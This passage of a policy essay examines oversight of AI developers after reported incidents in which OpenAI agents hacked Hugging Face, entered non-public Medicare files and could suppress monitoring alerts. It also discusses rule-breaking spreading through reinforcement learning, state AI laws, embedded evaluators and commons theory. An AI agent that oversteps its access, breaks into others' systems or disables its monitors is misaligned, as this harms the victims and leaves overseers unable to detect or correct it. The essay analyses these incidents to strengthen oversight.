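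Rule-breaking can also spread through training. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to make the successful behaviour more likely. If one agent gets a high score by breaking a rule, and the developer trains on that result without detecting the violation, later copies may all become more likely to break the rule from this common cause, even if they never exchange a message.

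### What data would separate them

Researchers could use the logs to find when each agent first broke a rule and what it had read by then. If most agents broke a rule before reading anything about the others, contagion can't explain their first violations. If most had read about the others first, the evidence would be less conclusive, because an agent already looking for a way to cheat might be more likely to find the message board.

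OpenAI tested several models, so investigators could also compare how models that had read the same messages behaved. If only the main research model joined in the misbehaviour, its training was probably important. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to determine whether separate copies colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address its cause.

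The investigation into the July attack was too narrow to settle these questions. OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of the investigators' report gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods leave out May, when the behaviour emerged.

An experiment would be more convincing than the logs. Researchers could rerun the same tasks in a secure copy of the environment, with no access to real systems, and randomize what each agent sees.

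| What the agents see | If rule-breaking spreads by contact | If the model has a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | Few break the rules | Many break the rules |
| Harmless messages only | Few | Many |
| Reports that others broke the rules, without methods | Many, if restraint is what spreads | Many |
| The original messages, shown to a different model | Many | Few |

If agents joined in only when the messages included a method, the messages spread know-how. A mixed result is quite possible. For example, 10% of agents might break the rules alone, and 58%, the share that joined the July attack, might do so after reading the messages. Better isolation would then prevent most of the violations, but the developer would have to fix the training to prevent the rest.

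### AI agents that share a resource

Research on groups of AI agents gives some reason to expect them to influence each other. Telukunta and colleagues summarise experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions. The groups also had biases that no single agent had shown. But these experiments don't show whether agents would copy one that cheats, because players in a coordination game gain by matching each other, while an agent that takes too much from a shared resource gains at the others' expense.

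Tomašev and colleagues propose several sanctions for such cases. One is a fee for adding duplicate entries to a shared database, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for every agent that uses it. The fee would rise with the amount of duplication, so an agent adding 95% redundant material would pay a lot and one adding new, verifiable facts would pay little.

Another proposal is that agents deposit a stake before taking on important work, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. The less reliable the overseer is, the larger the stake must be. If cheating is worth 10 and the overseer detects half of all cases, the stake has to exceed 20. If the overseer shares the agent's blind spots and detects only a quarter, the stake has to exceed 40.

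A forfeited stake may not influence an agent the way a fine influences a farmer, because the loss falls on the agent's owner, who might retrain the agent or treat the stakes as a business expense. Removing the offender may achieve little if the owner replaces it with a copy that behaves the same way.

*Distributional AGI Safety* offers these measures as ideas to develop and test, and one important test is much easier to run with AI agents than with people. Few villages would risk suspending their checks, but a researcher can start 100 identical groups of agents, give each a simulated fishery with two monitors, and switch off one or both monitors in some groups. One agent would visibly overfish in half of the groups, and in some of those the other agents would also see it fined.

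If Ostrom's argument applies to agents, overfishing should spread mainly where both monitors are gone, and the visible fine should slow it. Running the test with copies of one model and then with a mix of models would show how much the agents' similarity adds to the risk. The results might not carry over to real work, because some models behave differently when they appear to recognise that they are being tested, as Kumar and Jha note.

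## Layered oversight of AI developers

OpenAI was running its agents with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer can weaken any check it runs itself, so other people have to watch the developer. Its employees, outside evaluators, state attorneys general, European regulators and the victims of AI incidents can each do part of this, mostly under arrangements that began in 2025 or 2026.

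### Who can find a breach and who can punish it

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 came first, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety policy and report critical safety incidents to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so they cover practically every major developer in the world.

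| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

California's terms come from Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, and the Illinois deadline and penalties come from a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. An amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

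Suppose that following a rule would delay a product by a week and cost the developer $10 million. A fine of $1 million would not deter the developer from breaking the rule, even if the state was certain to find out. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million.

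More people can find a breach than can punish one:

| Who | How they would learn of a breach | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety staff | Logs and tests | Fix the problem or ask managers to stop the work |
| Employees who speak out | What they see at work | Tell a regulator or the public |
| Outside evaluators | Access agreed with the developer | Publish findings |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Access required by law | Report on compliance |
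| State attorneys general | Developers' reports, tips and subpoenas | Sue for penalties and court orders |
| EU AI Office | Documents and information it requests | Open the way to a fine |
| Victims | Their own systems | Go public or sue |

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's penalties. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers added an amendment saying the bill does not let private citizens sue. If the attorney general did nothing, a developer could fail an audit every year without paying a penalty under the act.

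Older laws can provide a backup, as two cases in California show. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, using laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A few days earlier, four civil-society groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than damages. If Bonta settled his case with OpenAI on easy terms, the groups could continue theirs.

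The two cases aren't fully independent. Both groups of plaintiffs filed in San Francisco Superior Court and rely on the same unfair-competition law. A ruling that narrowed this law would weaken both cases, though Bonta would still have his nuisance claim.

The penalties in Bonta's case look small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation per defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, they would together owe $400,000. The other remedies matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court had ruled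 on his allegations when he filed them, and OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

### Twelve weeks of silence about Medicare

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

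The Australian government didn't notice the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI found out only in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that the government's investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the agent. The government may have caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

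OpenAI's own disclosure was close to a single point of failure for this breach. Unlike Hugging Face, Australia had not spotted the intruder and could not raise the alarm itself. If OpenAI had not done its review, or had decided not to send the email, the breach could have come to light only through a leak by an employee or a lucky discovery by a government technician.

The new state laws might not have changed much, because the 72-hour reporting deadline that New York and Illinois will set applies only to critical safety incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists examples from the New York law, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that reads unpublished health statistics probably doesn't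 qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have missed the deadline, since it waited ten days even if it discovered the breach on the last day of August. It would also have had to report to officials in New York, who might not have told the Australian government.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, is reviewing its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and would support laws that make reporting mandatory. Such a law would help most if it covered small breaches and required developers to notify the victim as well as a regulator.

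### Checks that read the same records

Most outside checks rely on records that the developer keeps. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year and logs 60 of them. An auditor, an evaluator and a state office all work from those logs, and each independently spots half of the logged incidents. Together they find about 53. Adding a fourth reader of the same logs would raise the total to about 56, but adding a victim who notices a fifth of all incidents without needing the logs would raise it to about 62.

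One weakness in California's case against OpenAI is that the figure of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI itself. A subpoena should give the state its own way to get evidence, but California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

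Logs can also fail before anybody decides what to disclose. According to the Associated Press, Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this, even an honest developer might have no record of an incident to report.

Employees can see things that the logs don't record. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns, and the policy has a section on reporting outside the company. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, which asks AI companies to publish such policies, called OpenAI's the most comprehensive among frontier developers. Illinois will also require confidential reporting channels and protect employees who use them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the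 Bar on Frontier AI*.

These protections have already come under strain. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

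Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. His dismissal affected two checks, because he was both an employee who might have spoken up and a contact who knew where evaluators should look. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. Even if OpenAI was right about its rules, that fear could keep a worried employee from using the reporting channels.

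### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents, or what its staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

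In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On September 29, the leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic acted first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

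OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, the day California sued it. Their work is mostly complementary:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors |
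| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Some of these checks overlap. If METR misses a sign of deception in the training run, Apollo might find it while studying whether training rewards deception. But if Transluce finds nothing wrong with OpenAI's tests, nobody else is assigned to recheck them.

The arrangements are also short and narrow. Apollo will send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names but can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons,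 but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators by pointing out what the evaluators have missed. An evaluator who meets only approved employees will find some problems, but will probably miss those that managers don't know about or would rather not discuss.

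The publication rules could hide some of what evaluators learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what the information was.

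Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. By late November, employee-like access had begun at Anthropic, according to the company, while OpenAI had agreed to a more limited arrangement.

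These evaluators can warn the public, other developers and the authorities, but they cannot fine anyone. Their value therefore depends on who reads their reports and what those readers can do.

### Who pays the auditor

From 2028, large developers must themselves hire the independent firm that audits their compliance with the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Factories in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the reform there, and those auditors failed to report most violations.

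Illinois legislators set standards for auditors' qualifications, and the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements on access, record-keeping and publication. Gujarat's scheme may have lacked these rules, but it had others for its auditors. An AI auditor who wants next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had.

Illinois could adopt Gujarat's remedy without creating a new tax. Developers must already pay fees towards the cost of running the state's law, as Cooley (2026) notes. Illinois could collect the audit money in the same way, assign auditors at random and pay a second firm to repeat part of each audit. But few firms may know enough to audit a frontier model, and random assignment achieves little with only two or three candidates.

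Money also complicates voluntary evaluation. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But it will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but a harsh report might cost it more than that contract. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

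The main readers of Goodfire's findings at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, so to Mowshowitz it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but helping a client fix its models is a different job from publicly judging that client.

Nonprofit evaluators may cover their own costs, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which they do. The developer then doesn't control their income, but it still controls their access, which an evaluator may value just as much.

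### What could disable several checks at once

Because a major developer has to comply with all three state laws, an attorney general in New York could act on a violation that California ignored. But the laws are similar enough to share gaps. A developer below the $500 million threshold escapes the heavier duties in all three states, and if an incident like the Medicare breach isn't serious enough to report in New York, it may not be in Illinois either.

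The federal government could also weaken all of them at once. Government Technology described a federal executive order that threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that regulate AI. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the California Attorney General announced that he and other members of a coalition of 36 attorneys general had asked Congress not to override state AI laws. One act of Congress could displace these laws, as nationalisation displaced village rules in Nepal. European law would still apply, and general laws on nuisance and unfair competition might too, depending on the act's wording.

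Developers can also create shared weaknesses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both California's law and the EU AI Act. Using one document saves effort and prevents contradictions, but if OpenAI has overlooked a risk, regulators in California and the EU will receive the same incomplete account.

METR now works inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI, and has investigated incidents at both. Its experience with one company probably helps it at the other. But if its methods miss a kind of deception, they could miss it at both companies. Two evaluators with different methods would give more protection, especially if one checked a sample of what the other had cleared.

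### Whether developers comply on condition that rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI added a statement to its safety policy that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. Anthropic's policy became more conditional in February 2026, when the company dropped a pledge to pause development that had applied regardless of what competitors did.

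These clauses resemble the conditional promise that Ostrom's users made to each other. They show that the companies want to be free to respond to a rival, but not that either has weakened a safeguard because a rival did. A company could also use the clause as an excuse for something it already wanted to do.

The pledges of September 2026 suggest that developers can copy each other's good behaviour too. Anthropic made an offer that didn't depend on anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. But both companies were under pressure after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and either might have invited evaluators in even if the other hadn't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord when it announced its programme. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge in the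 announcement.

OpenAI's narrower terms will provide a better test of whether compliance is strongly conditional. If it is, we would expect Anthropic to be tempted to restrict METR's access to match, or OpenAI to widen its own terms after seeing Anthropic's arrangement work. OpenAI's pilots last from six weeks to four months, so both companies will soon have to decide what comes next. Interpreting their choices would require knowing what else had changed, such as a new law or another accident.

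Conditional promises are risky in a small group because, as in Granovetter's model, one company's threshold for dropping a safeguard can decide whether the others drop it too. Outside evaluation could reduce this risk by showing each company what the others are doing. Anthropic's staff can't inspect OpenAI's training runs, but they can read METR's report on them. Audits give Levi's taxpayers similar reassurance about each other. Outside evaluation works less well if the evaluated company can redact the evidence, because a suspicious rival may assume the worst about what is missing.

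Selective enforcement could undermine this reassurance. OpenAI replied to the California suit by calling misaligned model activity a challenge that every major lab had identified (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That doesn't excuse what happened at Hugging Face, but if regulators pursue only the developer that admits to 80 incidents, others will learn to look less carefully or admit less. Regulators could avoid this by giving developers some credit for prompt disclosure and looking for incidents at those that report none.

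### The case against more layers

Several laws on the same subject can mean separate forms, deadlines and lawyers for each. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. But another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states' laws are so similar that they have in effect created a national standard.

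Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that the states' deadlines for reporting incidents differ. The deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that reports an incident to every state within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. State laws would conflict if one required a developer to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

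States can also reduce paperwork without removing a check. New York's new AI office can accept incident reports made under some other laws in place of its own, but must stop if they no longer qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original was too broad and unspecific. But the same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Harmonising laws saves lawyers time, but it can also lead more states to adopt the weakest version.

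A harder objection is that each overseer may leave the work to another. In Illinois, both the emergency management agency and the attorney general receive a developer's incident report, and either could assume that the other has called the developer. If three states receive the report, each could leave the investigation to the other two. The states could agree in advance which one leads each case and which one steps in if nothing has happened after, say, 30 days. This would keep the backup and make it clear who had neglected the work.

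More evaluators also mean more people with access to dangerous models and trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledges that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. Sagan's worry about guards applies here, because any new insider could steal what he is supposed to protect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment and for disclosing conflicts of interest. Those precautions are sensible, but a need for secrecy can't explain every restriction, since employees who already have access to the information gain no new secrets by talking to an evaluator inside the building.

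Perhaps the worst outcome would be a layer of oversight that reassures people without checking much. A company could cite four respected evaluators who had examined only four narrow questions. Apollo Research tries to prevent this by insisting on the right to publish the conditions and limits of its work. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. By that standard, adding a second evaluator is less useful than setting a firm rule for what happens when the first one finds a problem.

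### Where the comparison with a commons breaks down

Ostrom's users had a reason to watch their neighbours because they lost water or fish when one cheated. The people endangered by an AI developer's mistakes are mostly outsiders. Australian patients don't train AI models, have no vote on OpenAI's safety policy and can't see its agents at work. A rival developer might gain customers when OpenAI has an accident, although it could also suffer if the public stopped trusting AI companies or a government tightened the rules for all of them.

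The few companies involved should find it easier to agree on rules than the farmers on a large canal, but they are harder to punish. A village can deny a water thief his turn and carry on, whereas a government that shut down one of five leading developers would disrupt the many businesses and people that use its models. Each developer is also large enough to influence the rules it must follow. The changes to the Illinois bill included clarifications that addressed Anthropic's concerns. Ostrom thought users should help make their own rules, but the users she studied also suffered most of the harm from a bad rule.

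Small first penalties also make less sense for AI developers. A Valencian farmer who stole one turn of water did limited harm, but a developer's first serious violation might be catastrophic. The civil-society groups cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. A developer can't pay for damage on that scale, so fines and lawsuits would come too late. Shiwa during the drought is a closer comparison than a canal in normal times, because the villagers there prevented the first breach by patrolling together.

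AI developers also change too fast for customs to settle. Castellón's two surviving books of fines are 43 years apart and describe much the same canal. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. Illinois will begin audits about 18 months after its governor signed the law. Analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect the number of models above the laws' computing threshold to grow from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030. An office that can examine 30 models properly would have less than a sixth as much time per model if it had to examine 200.

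The part of Ostrom's argument that best applies to AI oversight is the value of a watcher with something to lose, like the next farmer in line at Valencia. To play a similar role, outsiders would need prompt notice when an agent has entered their systems, enough access to the logs to understand what it did, and a court or regulator that has to hear their complaint.
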